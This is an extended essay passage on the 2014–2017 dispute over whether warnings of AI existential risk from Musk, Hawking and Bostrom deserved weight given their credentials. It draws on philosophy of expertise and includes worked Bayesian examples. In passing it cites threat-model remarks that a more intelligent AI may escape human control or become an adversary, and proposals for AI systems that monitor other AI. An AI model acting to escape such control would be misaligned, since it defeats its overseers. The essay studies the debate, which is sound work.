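Giannandrea gave a more substantive argument ahead of a Google conference on people and AI systems. "The real safety question, if you want to call it that," he said in MIT Technology Review's *Forget Killer Robots*, is that systems trained on biased data will be biased. Machine-learning systems were already making millions of decisions every minute and spreading into medicine and law. That is a good reason to worry about bias, but it has no bearing on whether a superintelligent system would be safe, and a person could worry about both without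 contradiction.

### Replies without credentials

After Musk's speech to U.S. governors, Discover asked a number of specialists for comment for *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*. The four who worked in computer science or robotics disagreed with him to varying degrees, but none of them mentioned his training. It would be wrong to conclude that AI researchers mostly answered Musk by pointing to his lack of qualifications.

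Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, called Musk's preoccupation a distraction from AI's effects on jobs and weapons. He thought AI needed regulation "like the Pacific ocean needs global warming". He wanted research on "AI guardians", systems that would monitor other AI systems and help keep them within the law.

Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, called Musk's speech alarmist. He thought machines as smart as people were probably at least half a century away, and that safety researchers would have worked out the necessary safeguards by then. But he agreed with Musk that governments should start regulating at once. He wanted them to begin with what he called the "stupid AI" of the day, such as biased algorithms and autonomous weapons. Walsh's confidence depended on people taking the long-term danger seriously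 enough to work on it, and Musk was paying for some of that work.

Fei-Fei Li, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, nearly rejected the idea of a boundary. If humanity was truly worried about a technology, she said, "all walks and voices of life" should have a part in developing and applying it. Raja Chatila, who chaired an AI ethics initiative at the engineering association IEEE, said the greater immediate risk came from companies that put growth and shareholder value above people's wellbeing.

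Two older dismissals in the New Yorker profile also don't mention training. Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, told Khatchadourian that it was ridiculous to discuss such things so early because "A.I. is eons away". Jaron Lanier, by then a researcher at Microsoft, denied that there was an honest debate, saying it was "really about religion".

### The JASON report

The most official dismissal came from JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government. The Department of Defense sponsored its January 2017 study, *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence*. The panel used "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean machines that could do any task a human might, rather than systems built for particular tasks.

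The panel called the supposed existential threats from AI at best "uninformed", according to Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*, and cited Musk's remark about the biggest existential threat as its example. It said these threats did not match the directions in which AI research was advancing fastest, and came instead from dire predictions about AGI, which it called "one small area of research within AI".

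"Uninformed" is a judgement about the people giving the warnings. The rest of the passage also draws a boundary, but within AI research, which is unusual. The panel separated the large, productive part of the field from a small speciality whose visibility "among futurists, science fiction writers, and the public" was out of proportion to its size or success. It advised its readers, officials who decide what research to fund, to keep their spending on AGI modest and to give significant support to systems that augment human abilities.

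JASON argued that recent successes, such as AlphaGo's, came from deep neural networks, which people can train to produce a suitable output for a given input, and were no breakthrough in general machine cognition. The panel also complained that "autonomy" could mean either setting one's own goals or following complicated rules in response to sensors, much as an automatic system does. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the panel said that existing weapons had some autonomy of the second kind but were not even a small step towards the first.

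This serious point about weapons corrects a confusion, but it is a weaker answer to the warnings about superintelligence, since Bostrom had not claimed that existing systems were close to it. The panel also remarked that the boundary between existing AI and hoped-for AGI "keeps being shifted by AI successes". If so, the small size of AGI research in 2017 was a poor guide to what the rest of the field might produce.

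Other parts of the report are closer to safety researchers' concerns than the word "uninformed" suggests. The panel wrote that deep neural networks were "almost unknowably intricate" and could fail in ways that people had very little intuition for. It was unclear whether engineers could verify such systems by the usual methods, which the panel considered a potential roadblock to using them in lethal weapons.

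JASON's members came from many sciences, traditionally physics above all, and they based the study on unclassified briefings, largely from academics. Some of them, much like Hawking, were scientists assessing AI from outside the field.

Motherboard also asked two outsiders for their views. Andrew Owen Martin, secretary of a British society for AI research, went further than JASON and called AGI impossible. He argued that the two main approaches to AI were nothing like human learning, so there was no reason to expect them ever to match it. But AI might match human learning by a different method, just as aeroplanes fly differently from birds. Max Tegmark, another of Hawking's co-authors, agreed with the panel that existential threats were unlikely in the near term, but thought autonomous weapons were an urgent problem.

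### How the four targets differed

Researchers criticized Musk most harshly, though for different reasons. Brooks treated him as an outsider, while Etzioni objected that he was too involved in AI to talk as he did.

In Carmichael's article *Why the Artificial Intelligence Community Doesn't Like Elon Musk*, from around late 2016, Etzioni called Musk "irresponsible, disingenuous" and said he had never heard anybody say anything good about him. He objected to Musk's conduct, arguing that Musk had invested heavily in AI and built self-driving cars but used "literally religious imagery" to attack the field. Etzioni feared that Musk's millions of Twitter followers would lose sight of what AI was doing to jobs and privacy. Stephan Bugaj, an executive at the robot maker Hanson Robotics, made a similar complaint. He asked why people like Musk, if they were not building robots that we should be afraid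 of, did not say so loudly.

These are mostly personal criticisms rather than boundary work, because they would apply equally to a trained computer scientist who ran Tesla and talked about demons. The danger could be real even if Etzioni was right about Musk's sincerity.

Etzioni spoke of Bostrom quite differently in the same article. He disagreed with many of Bostrom's conclusions but said Bostrom was "building a serious research center" and that its investigations had merit. He thought it reasonable to consider hostile AI on a scale of 50 or 100 years. He even counted Bostrom's profession in his favour, since a philosopher "thinks on the long-term scale". He had told Khatchadourian much the same in 2015, although he also dismissed the fear of intelligent machines as a "Frankenstein complex". He said he would not rule out being wrong about the rate of progress, but he was a scientist and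 wanted to see evidence.

But an unnamed fellow of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional body, called Bostrom a "professional scare monger", as BioEdge reported, and compared him to Donald Trump. Etzioni included the comment in a short article about his survey of AI researchers, published in MIT Technology Review in autumn 2016.

In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Stuart Russell and the Yale political scientist Allan Dafoe disputed the survey and accused Etzioni of attacking Bostrom personally. They also said he had ignored the core argument of Bostrom's book, which did not assume that superintelligence was near.

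They also answered the complaint that people who talk about doom forget the benefits of AI. They wrote that nuclear engineers who study meltdowns are not forgetting the benefits of cheap electricity. On 2 November Etzioni apologised for quoting the comparison with Trump. He had already written to Bostrom, who accepted the apology.

The researchers were more restrained about Hawking than about Musk. Brooks named Hawking as an example of someone outside the field, but none of them accused Hawking, who had no car company to promote, of bad faith or self-promotion, as Etzioni did with Musk.

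Ryan Calo, himself a law professor, made the bluntest statement about credentials. In an essay that The Irish Times (2017) quoted in August 2017, he wrote that claims of an AI apocalypse came almost entirely from people such as Musk, Hawking and Bostrom "who possess no formal training in the field". He thought this was because nothing in the research literature suggested that AI could fully model the intelligence of even a lower mammal.

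Calo was wrong about Bostrom, whose first degree included AI, and he had to write "almost exclusively" because Russell was an exception. Calo was also judging who counted as an AI researcher without being one himself.

In the essay itself, Calo argued more carefully that AI posed no existential threat in the foreseeable future. If policymakers focused too much on one, they might neglect harms that AI was already causing, and research on those harms might lose funding. Stanford CIS's *Elon Musk's Freak-Out Over Killer Robots Distracts from Our Real AI Problems* quotes him from Wired as saying that it was always interesting to hear Musk talk about AI killing us when a person had died in a self-driving car that Musk built.

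Bostrom was kinder about Musk. He told Carmichael he admired Musk for giving money to useful research when most people who worried about AI only talked. But he thought that once the public knew about the problem, further alarm was counterproductive because it might alienate the AI researchers who would eventually have to implement any safety techniques.

### The silence about Yudkowsky

Researchers in these years mostly ignored Yudkowsky. Ng, Brooks, Domingos, Etzioni and Giannandrea did not mention him in any of their replies, and Calo left him off his list of people without training, though Yudkowsky never went to college. Khatchadourian mentioned the institute Yudkowsky co-founded in one sentence of the New Yorker profile, but referred to him only as its "primary founder", a former member of an online transhumanist group who published a stream of writing about the dangers of AI.

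The silence is hard to interpret. Some researchers may have thought him not worth answering, and others may never have read him. He was also much less famous than Musk or Hawking, so reporters had less reason to ask about him. Russell and Norvig's textbook mentions him, so at least some people in the field thought his work worth noting.

### Musk and Zuckerberg

Musk used the argument about expertise himself. On 23 July 2017, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, was answering questions on a live video when a viewer asked about an interview in which Musk had said that AI was his largest fear. The Next Web (2017) reports that Zuckerberg said he was optimistic and did not understand the "naysayers" who "drum up these doomsday scenarios". He called their negativity "pretty irresponsible".

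Musk replied on Twitter two days later that he had talked to Zuckerberg about the subject and that Zuckerberg's understanding of it was "limited". Samuelson (2017), in *Elon Musk Just Dissed Mark Zuckerberg's Understanding of Artificial Intelligence*, called the remark the latest punch in a continuing fight.

The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018) traces the quarrel between Zuckerberg and Musk to a dinner in Palo Alto. The guests included Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory.

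Neither man was an AI researcher, though both employed many. Zuckerberg justified his optimism by saying that AI would improve people's lives in many ways, but that does not show that the technology is safe. Musk's tweet gave no reason for his view. It criticized Zuckerberg's knowledge rather than a profession's, so it is closer to a personal attack than to boundary work. It resembles what Musk had told the governors ten days earlier, that people who understood the state of AI would be afraid. On that view, anyone who was calm had not understood AI, so the calm of experts could not be evidence against him.

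### Researchers who took the warnings seriously

The Fusion article that featured Ng also presented Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, as a practitioner who was less relaxed. He had made an AI ethics board a condition of selling the company to Google. Khatchadourian writes that another condition barred anyone from using DeepMind's work for espionage or defence. Hassabis probably meant these terms, since he made the sale depend on them. But he said that all technologies are neutral and that people can use them for good or ill, which is a worry about misuse and does not commit him to Bostrom's argument about harm without malice.

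Russell did accept Bostrom's argument, and he told other researchers a story about physics to explain that breakthroughs can come suddenly, so they should not rely on AI being far away. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist alive, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark in the newspaper and thought of the nuclear chain reaction within a day. The story shows that a leading practitioner can be badly wrong about his own field, though a single example can't show how often that happens.

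Russell also thought the critics had left the main question unanswered. He told Khatchadourian that Bostrom and others had described problems that might arise if people built a superintelligence, and that as far as he knew, nobody had proved these problems were not real.

A few years before Bostrom's book, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the AAAI, gathered researchers at Asilomar in California to consider the effects of their work. Most were sceptical of an intelligence explosion. Bart Selman of Cornell, who helped to run the panel on long-term questions, remembered the general view as "it's all academic—it's not going to happen". But David McAllester, who chaired that panel, told Khatchadourian that claiming 99 per cent certainty that people were safe for the next 50 years "feels like hubris to me".

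The mood had changed by January 2015, when Tegmark hosted a meeting in Puerto Rico that led to an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Many prominent researchers signed it, and so did Musk, Bostrom and Etzioni. People who disagreed about how likely catastrophe was could all sign it because it only asked for more research.

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the main developers of deep learning, the technique behind most of the recent progress, was harder to place. Khatchadourian heard him talk with Bostrom after a conference at the Royal Society in London in 2015. Hinton placed himself in "the camp that is hopeless", but he did not expect human-level AI before 2070, a timeline close to Walsh's.

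Hinton expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he did the research anyway, he answered that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". Khatchadourian then asked him whether people could control an AI. Hinton said that a baby can control its mother because biology has wired her that way, but that otherwise there was "not a good track record" of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones.

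## Does building AI make someone an expert on its dangers?

When Brooks said that Hawking and Rees "don't work in AI themselves", he left his listeners to work out why that mattered. Remarks like his depend on an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. The people who warn that AI threatens humanity do not work in AI.
2. Whether AI threatens humanity is a question within AI research.
3. On questions within AI research, people who work in AI are reliable judges and outsiders are not.
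4. So the warnings deserve little weight.

None of the critics stated the argument this way, and some, such as Ng and Etzioni, relied mostly on other arguments. But anyone who cites job titles as a reason not to worry needs something like all three premises. If one is false, the conclusion doesn't follow, though it could still be true for another reason. Premise 1 can be checked by counting, and Russell is already an exception to it. Premises 2 and 3 would matter even if everyone who gave a warning had been an outsider.

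Defenders of the warnings also appealed to credentials. In spring 2016 Adam Elkus wrote in *Slate* that Russell should "brush up on his A.I. History". Conn (2016) replied for the Future of Life Institute in *When AI Journalism Goes Bad*, remarking that Elkus apparently did not know Russell had co-written the field's most influential textbook. Conn also complained that Elkus had relied on a single interview and given Russell a position he did not hold, which would have been a fair objection whatever Russell's qualifications.

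### Is the danger a question within AI research?

The best reason to accept premise 2 is that the warnings are about a kind of machine. Whether a program can keep improving itself and whether the methods behind AlphaGo will work on other tasks are questions about algorithms. Yudkowsky himself treated the whole dispute as a factual one about algorithms.

For some technical questions, almost everyone agrees that only a few specialists should decide. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) call these specialists the core-set, the scientists whose experiments or theories bear directly on a controversy, and there may be only a dozen of them. When physicists argue about whether someone has detected gravitational waves, few people think that politicians or novelists should help to settle it. If the danger from AI is a question of that sort, philosophers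 and entrepreneurs shouldn't help to settle it either.

A defender of premise 2 can also grant that parts of the question lie outside AI research. The warnings come true only if several things happen, so a critic has to rule out only one of them. An engineer who knows there is no water behind a dam does not need to study the town below it. Likewise, a computer scientist who knew that nobody could build a superintelligent system could ignore the philosophy and the politics.

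This is a good argument, but only if the researcher's knowledge is close to conclusive. Someone who merely thinks superintelligence is unlikely still has to ask how bad the result would be and whether people could prevent it. Few AI researchers claimed to be that sure. According to the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), the most-cited AI scientists said in a survey that they strongly expected machines to be able to do most human jobs at some point this century, but thought it very hard to predict when.

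Without conclusive evidence from one field, the question becomes what the philosopher Ballantyne (2019) calls a hybridized question in *Epistemic Trespassing*. People can answer such questions well only with evidence or skills from two or more fields. His example is the cause of the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, which palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study.

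The arguments about AI also draw on different fields. Bostrom's reply to the objection that a clever machine would discover morality is philosophical. Musk's claim that no company would slow down alone is about economic incentives, and people who train neural networks have no special ability to assess it. How much harm a hostile system could do depends partly on how well people have protected banks and power grids. Russell thought AI research would need other fields too. Conn quotes him predicting at a 2015 World Economic Forum talk that "in the future, moral philosophy will be a key industry sector".

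Collins and Evans give another reason to doubt premise 2. They point out that scientists can expect to settle some disputes eventually by experiment, such as whether a certain genetically modified potato harms rats' stomachs. But in what they call historical sciences, researchers study a single course of events that is too complicated to model accurately and cannot be repeated. Their example is global warming, which is also "reflexive" because its course depends partly on what people decide to do about it. For such questions, they argue, experts on politics and policy belong among the technical experts.

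They do not apply this to superintelligence, but it fits well. Nobody can repeat the arrival of superintelligence to measure how often it ends in disaster. The outcome also depends on how companies and governments behave, which the warnings may influence. AI researchers would still be essential, just as climate scientists are.

Premise 2 is also a judgement about which other fields are relevant, and specialists can get that wrong. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, radioactive fallout contaminated the hills of Cumbria in northern England. *Expertise revisited II* (Collins, Evans and Weinel, 2016) describes how government scientists treated this as a problem of radioactive isotopes in soil and plants. They saw no need for the local sheep farmers, who knew how sheep live on those hills and how rainwater moves across them. If the scientists had defined the problem as one of sheep farming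 on radioactive pasture, they would have needed the farmers' knowledge as well.

Collins and colleagues don't trust politicians or the public to choose the relevant experts either. They cite Laetrile, a supposed cancer cure that won popular support. They propose that specialists in the field choose together with social scientists who understand expertise. Collins and colleagues are such social scientists, so they are recommending people like themselves, but their cases do show that neither specialists nor laypeople always choose well.

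So premise 2 is true only in the weak sense that nobody can answer the question well without AI research. The practitioner argument depends on the stronger claim that AI research is enough to answer it well.

### What practitioners know

Premise 3 has considerable support. People who build a technology see it fail, while outsiders mostly see demonstrations. Collins and Evans observe that scientists inside a dispute are slower to become certain than those further away, because they keep hearing objections, while the others rely on simplified accounts from journals, colleagues and the news.

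One of their examples is a December 1984 experiment in which two American government agencies crashed a remotely controlled Boeing 720 to test a fuel designed to reduce fires. Television viewers saw the plane burn, and newspapers called the fuel a failure. Experts noticed that the crash had been more severe than planned because a steel pylon had entered one of the engines. They thought some passengers could have escaped, and found a lot of unburned fuel, which had at first helped cool the flames.

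Brooks made much the same point about AlphaGo's victories. Premise 3 is probably right for questions like this, about what an existing system can do and why. But nobody in 2017 could examine a superintelligent system as the investigators in 1984 had examined the wreck, and the more a machine differs from those a person has built, the less their practical experience helps them understand it.

The premise also implies that everyone outside AI is equally ignorant. Collins and Evans distinguish several kinds of expertise. A person with contributory expertise can do the work of a field and add to it. Someone with interactional expertise can discuss the field intelligently with specialists but cannot do the work, like some sociologists who have spent years among physicists. Referred expertise comes from one field and helps a person in another. For example, the manager of a large physics project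 may never have done the experiments but knows from doing research elsewhere what they involve. In their 2016 paper, Collins and his co-authors add that technical expertise transfers this way only if the person also learns to speak the language of the new field.

Hawking had contributory expertise in theoretical physics and none in AI. At best, he brought referred expertise to AI. Collins and Evans argue that scientists who speak outside their specialism have no more technical authority than anyone else, and they describe the wider scientific community as "indistinguishable from the citizenry". Hawking's answers on Reddit show that he understood the argument about goals and survival, which suggests some interactional expertise, though a few prepared answers are weak evidence.

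Musk had run engineering companies, so he probably had referred expertise in managing technical projects. He also had access to advanced AI, as he told the governors. But Ballantyne distinguishes having a field's evidence from having the skill to interpret it, and access provides only the evidence. Musk may have learned that skill from his engineers, but nothing he said in public between 2014 and 2017 shows that he had.

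Bostrom was a contributory expert in philosophy and in the study of existential risk, where others used his definitions. Given his technical training, he probably also had interactional expertise in AI. If the question spans several fields, he was a specialist in part of it. His position was unusual. According to Cardiff University's page on this research, few people master a field's language without doing its work, because most learn it on the job.

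Yudkowsky is the hardest to classify. His lack of a degree matters little on Collins and Evans's account, which counts the Cumbrian farmers as experts although they had no scientific qualifications. He had helped to develop his institute's mathematical research on AI, so he had contributory expertise in that research. But astrologers are also skilled at astrology, and Collins and Evans would not consult them. They admit that they say almost nothing about which fields deserve a hearing, except that a field's expertise should be continuous with that of recognised experts. Russell and Norvig discuss Yudkowsky in their textbook, which suggests that his field met this condition, though most other researchers ignored him, which is some evidence that it did not.

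"Works in AI" is just as broad a label. In *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, a talk on the same controversy, Galanos divides AI experts into those who work on symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and symbols, and connectionists, who work on neural networks. If authority belongs to the core-set, someone who builds household robots is not automatically an authority on neural networks, and neither a roboticist nor a neural network researcher is automatically an authority on machines that do not exist yet.

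### Do researchers trespass too?

Ballantyne says experts commit "epistemic trespassing" when they judge questions in another field without the necessary evidence or skill. His leading example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel prizes for chemistry and peace and then insisted, despite contrary results from medical studies, that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Ballantyne thinks people who realise they are trespassing should usually become less confident, unless they learn the other field.

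This seems to support premise 3, but Ballantyne makes two exceptions that help some of those who gave warnings. He sees nothing wrong with investigating another field's questions, as long as one does not reach confident answers. He also allows experts to make conditional claims, such as "if the other field shows this, then that follows". Much of Bostrom's writing was conditional, since it concerned what a superintelligent system would do if somebody built one. Musk's warning to the governors had no such condition, so it is a clearer case of trespassing.

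Ballantyne's rule also applies to AI researchers. Feigenbaum, Ng and Walsh all made forecasts that reached half a century or much further ahead, and building a translation system does not obviously teach anyone to forecast that far.

Psychologists have found that skills often fail to carry over to new settings. Ballantyne describes a study of Brazilian children who could do the arithmetic needed to sell corn and peanuts in the street, but could not solve similar problems on paper at school. In another experiment, boys in Cincinnati shot at an underwater target, and those who had first learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the target's depth changed. The lesson helped because the new task was like the old one. Ballantyne concludes that people should doubt that their skills have carried over unless they know the two tasks share a structure or they have a record of success at the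 new one. Few AI researchers could point to a record of correct forecasts decades ahead.

Some of what the researchers said about the future still deserves attention. Ng was qualified to make his argument from machine translation, which was about his own field, but he was less qualified to guess how far off the danger was.

The researchers also made judgements about society. Ng compared the loss of jobs to AI with the effects of industrialisation, a subject for economists and historians. Brooks and Etzioni had firm views on regulation. Critics of the warnings who told the public to worry about jobs or bias instead of superintelligence were comparing two dangers, and an expert on today's systems might be a poor judge of either.

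One defence against a charge of trespassing is that the other field has nothing useful to offer. Ballantyne uses this defence to dismiss astrology, and a critic could say the same of writing about superintelligence. A post on the discussion site LessWrong, *on epistemic trespassing and intellectual modesty*, objects that this persuades only people who already think the other field is worthless. To persuade anyone else, the critic would have to show where the writing goes wrong, which takes an argument about AI rather than about who works in it.

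Another defence is that the trespasser's skills carry over to the new field. Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that this is true more often than most philosophers have recognised. But they add that a justified trespasser must also know how and to whom to defer, which includes taking the opinions of people in the field very seriously. A philosopher who read the AI literature closely could meet this standard, as could a roboticist who read Bostrom closely.

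Ballantyne suspects that most important questions require some trespassing, so he suggests that "we should never trespass alone". An outsider has better reason to believe an answer that has survived criticism from a colleague in the field. The May 2014 article is a good example, since three physicists wrote it with Russell.

### Galanos and the "expanding experts"

In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) studied the influence of what he or she calls "expanding experts", people with proven expertise in other fields whom the press and governments came to see as authorities on AI. Drawing on sociological research on expertise, Galanos assembled a chronology of these people's public statements from 2014 to 2018 and traced their effects on policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States.

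Galanos concludes that the statements helped establish the view of AI as an existential threat, and that AI experts were largely absent from the debates. Galanos recommends that governments include AI experts when making AI policy, and calls for research into the networks among the prestigious commentators, the origins and purposes of the new institutes that study future risks, and the long-term effects of both on AI research.

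A chronology is good evidence that officials heard the warnings, but weaker evidence that the warnings changed policy. As with Tyndall's speeches and the money that followed them, the order of events does not prove cause. Officials had other reasons to write about AI in these years, including its effects on jobs and the technology's rapid progress. Testimony from the officials who drafted the documents would be stronger evidence, as would a comparison with a country whose press had paid the warnings little attention.

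The claim that experts were largely absent also needs qualifying. Russell co-wrote the first of the 2014 warnings, and many prominent researchers signed the open letter of January 2015. They took part in the public debate, though they may have had little influence on policy documents.

The standard of expertise is also narrow. In the later talk, Galanos describes Hawking and Musk as having "little to no AI programming knowledge". Programming knowledge is a fair test of whether someone can build AI, but a poor one of whether they understand arguments about its effects. The same test could also exclude sociologists who write about AI policy.

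Galanos also wasn't trying to find out whether the warnings were correct. The recommendation to consult AI experts is sensible either way, because nobody can judge the warnings well without expert help.

In the doctoral thesis *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, Galanos (2023) blames public figures without technical training both for presenting AI as a solution to many problems and for presenting it as a nightmare. Anyone who discounts Musk's alarm because he lacks training has the same reason to discount Zuckerberg's optimism.

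### How a layperson can choose between experts

Most people who read about the dispute could not judge the technical claims. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asks how someone in that position can reasonably trust one supposed expert over another. He considers five kinds of evidence: the arguments each side gives, how many other experts agree, credentials and other experts' assessments, signs of bias, and past record.

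A speaker's credentials matter much less when a layperson can follow the argument and judge it directly. Russell's point that an optimiser pushes neglected variables to extremes is fairly easy to check with a simple example. But experts' arguments usually include claims that only other experts can assess. Goldman suggests that a layperson can then look at how each side handles objections. If one side answers them all and the other leaves some unanswered, the first side probably knows more.

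By that standard, Brooks did poorly when an interviewer objected that Musk meant future AI, because Brooks changed the subject to regulation. He did better on what AlphaGo's victories showed. Goldman warns that a quick and polished reply is not a reliable sign of knowledge, and a layperson may not be able to tell whether a reply answers the objection.

Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, since a university awards a degree when its teachers agree that the student has mastered what they consider the basic methods and facts. A doctorate in machine learning is therefore good evidence that its holder understands machine learning, but not that they can forecast what the technology will do to civilisation.

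On bias, Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Reports sponsored by drug companies reached unfavourable conclusions 5% of the time, compared with 38% for those sponsored by non-profits. Both sides of the AI dispute had financial interests. Bostrom's institute took money from Musk, while Ng and Giannandrea worked for companies that sold AI.

Goldman worries more about a bias that affects a whole field, because then a layperson gains little by asking a second expert. His example is a research community that exaggerates its evidence to win funding. Galanos found some support for this in interviews with 25 AI specialists in Britain for the 2023 thesis. Many admitted they often had to make slightly exaggerated promises to secure money. But someone who exaggerates what AI will soon do has no obvious reason to play down how powerful it could be, so this bias would not by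 itself explain the dismissals.

Goldman thinks a person's track record may be the best evidence laypeople have of that person's expertise. An ordinary person in 2000 could not work out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing there that day will know. When someone keeps making such predictions correctly, laypeople can see that the person has expertise without sharing it.

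Checking whether a prediction came true works badly for human extinction, since nobody would be left to check. A layperson could still check forecasts of smaller steps, such as when a program would beat a Go champion. The AI winters followed promises that researchers had failed to keep, which is a reason to distrust anyone who says that powerful AI is close. But experts can also be wrong when they say that a breakthrough is far away, as Rutherford was about atomic energy, and neither example shows that outsiders forecast better.

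### What a weak warning is worth

If premises 1 to 3 were all true and the people giving the warnings were poor judges of AI, it would follow that their warnings deserve little weight. But the warnings still wouldn't be a reason to think AI is safe. An example with invented numbers shows why.

A reader initially thinks there is a 5% chance that the danger is real, which means it would be real in 50 of 1,000 similar situations. A well-informed person then warns of the danger. Such a person would give this warning in 60% of the 50 cases where the danger is real and in 20% of the 950 where it is not, making 30 correct warnings and 190 false alarms. The reader should now believe that the chance of danger is 30 out of 220, or about 14%.

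A less informed person would give a warning in 50% of the cases where the danger is real and 40% of those where it is not, so a warning is only 1.25 times likelier when the danger is real. If the danger were real in 50 of 1,000 cases, this person would give 25 correct warnings and 380 false alarms, and only about 6% of the warnings would be correct.

The weak warning raises the reader's estimate only slightly. If the person were equally likely to raise the alarm whether or not the danger was real, the estimate would stay at 5%. A warning should lower the estimate only if the person is more likely to give it when the danger is not real, and nobody gave a reason to think that of Hawking or Musk.

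A calm practitioner can lower the estimate, however. Suppose that a practitioner is half as likely to be calm if the danger is real as if it is not. A reader who hears only from this person should lower the estimate from 5% to about 2.6%. Hearing the weak warning as well should raise it to about 3.2%. Because that is still below 5%, a careless reader might conclude that the warning lowered the estimate, when the practitioner's reassurance did.

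The best version of the practitioner argument is that the people who build AI would probably be among the first to notice if it were dangerous, so their calm is evidence of safety. The strength of that evidence depends on how many of them were actually calm and how well they could have foreseen the danger.

The example also covers only trust in a person's word. Once readers have checked that an argument is sound, they have a reason to accept it that doesn't depend on who made it. Hawking's word might move a reader's estimate by one percentage point, but the argument he repeated could move it much more or not at all.

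It is tempting to add up the experts on each side, but experts who share a source count for less than their number. Goldman shows this with the same kind of calculation. Let *H* be the claim that the danger is real, and suppose that two people, *X* and *Y*, both believe it. The strength of their combined testimony is

[P(*X* believes *H* | *H*) ÷ P(*X* believes *H* | not *H*)] × [P(*Y* believes *H* | *X* does, and *H*) ÷ P(*Y* believes *H* | *X* does, and not *H*)]

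The first bracket measures how much *X*'s opinion is worth alone, and the second measures what *Y* adds. If *Y* is equally likely to agree with *X* whether *X* is right or wrong, the second bracket equals 1 and *Y* adds nothing. This is true even if *Y* agrees with *X* only 40% of the time, as long as the figure is the same in both cases.

A reader who puts the chance of danger at 5% should raise it to about 14% after hearing a warning that is three times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. A second, independent warning of the same strength should raise it to about 32%. If the second person merely repeats the first, the estimate should stay at 14%. If the second person has checked some of the reasoning, so that their warning multiplies the odds by 1.5 instead of 3, the estimate should rise to about 19%.

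Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is not always true. For instance, if a follower is a good judge of people and chose carefully whom to follow, that choice is some evidence that the leader is reliable, though much weaker evidence than a second investigation would provide.

Several of the warnings shared sources. Musk recommended Bostrom's book, and Hawking credited Omohundro with a central part of his argument. Russell's agreement is stronger evidence than Musk's because Russell could test the argument against his knowledge of optimisation and might have rejected it.

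The dismissals should be discounted in the same way. Goldman notes that people who work in the same field very often influence each other or learn from the same third parties. Brooks, Pratt and Brady all disagreed with Musk at the same robotics event in July 2017. If all three were relying on the same experience of how hard it is to make robots work, their agreement was little stronger as evidence than one opinion. It would have been much stronger evidence if each had studied Bostrom's argument separately and found a mistake in it.

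## Counting the experts

Brooks and Calo said that the people warning about AI did not work in the field, and journalists often added that those who did were not worried. In Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), Ramez Naam answered Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates by quoting calm researchers, including Ng. Naam wrote that he was not an AI researcher himself, though he had managed some for many years. According to a Popular Science article, "genuine A.I. researchers" did not worry about superintelligence sneaking up on them.

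Naming a few worried researchers is enough to refute the claim that no AI researcher is worried, but testing the claim that few are worried requires deciding who belongs to the field and then surveying a fair sample of it.

### A letter and a list

The Future of Life Institute published its open letter on 11 January 2015. Musk and Hawking had signed it, but the institute's announcement, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015), credited it to "AI researchers from industry and academia". According to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by then. The total later passed 8,000.

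The list of prominent signatories in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) begins with Russell and Tom Dietterich, then president of the AAAI, and has Yudkowsky much further down. It includes all three founders of DeepMind, as well as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who later shared the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, for their work on deep learning.

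The letter calls only for more research and does not mention extinction or superintelligence, so signing it did not necessarily mean agreeing that AI was dangerous. Few engineers would dispute its statement that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The signatures are therefore weak evidence that researchers were afraid, but better evidence that many of them did not dismiss safety research as a concern only for outsiders.

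In May 2015 the blogger Scott Alexander complained that Naam and others kept quoting the same few "cherry-picked" researchers. He published a rival list, *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, on his blog, Slate Star Codex. He included only professors with highly cited papers and well-respected scientists in industry. Each had to have made several strong statements about extreme risk from superintelligent AI or about a "singularity", a point at which machines improve themselves far beyond human intelligence. Of the twelve people he listed, all but Alan Turing and Irving Good were alive.

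Some of the entries are strong evidence of concern about AI. David McAllester, whose work influenced the chess computer Deep Blue, had written that nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive, so it was prudent to consider how to make it friendly. Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning, had told a conference that "if we make superintelligent slaves, then we will have superintelligent adversaries". Other entries are weaker evidence. The roboticist Hans Moravec expected machines to surpass people by 2050, but he welcomed them as humanity's heirs.

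Even without Moravec, the list refutes the claim that no serious researcher was worried. It can't show how common the worry was, because Alexander went looking for people who had expressed it. He also had help from people at MIRI and the Future of Life Institute.

A reader of the blog compared the listed researchers to astrophysicists who believe in life on Mars, since people hopeful about such things are more likely to enter the field. Alexander replied that nobody should dismiss AI researchers as biased and everyone else as ignorant, because that would leave no one to trust. Another reader answered that both groups might be untrustworthy for different reasons. That is possible, but a critic who takes this view can't rely on unworried AI researchers either.

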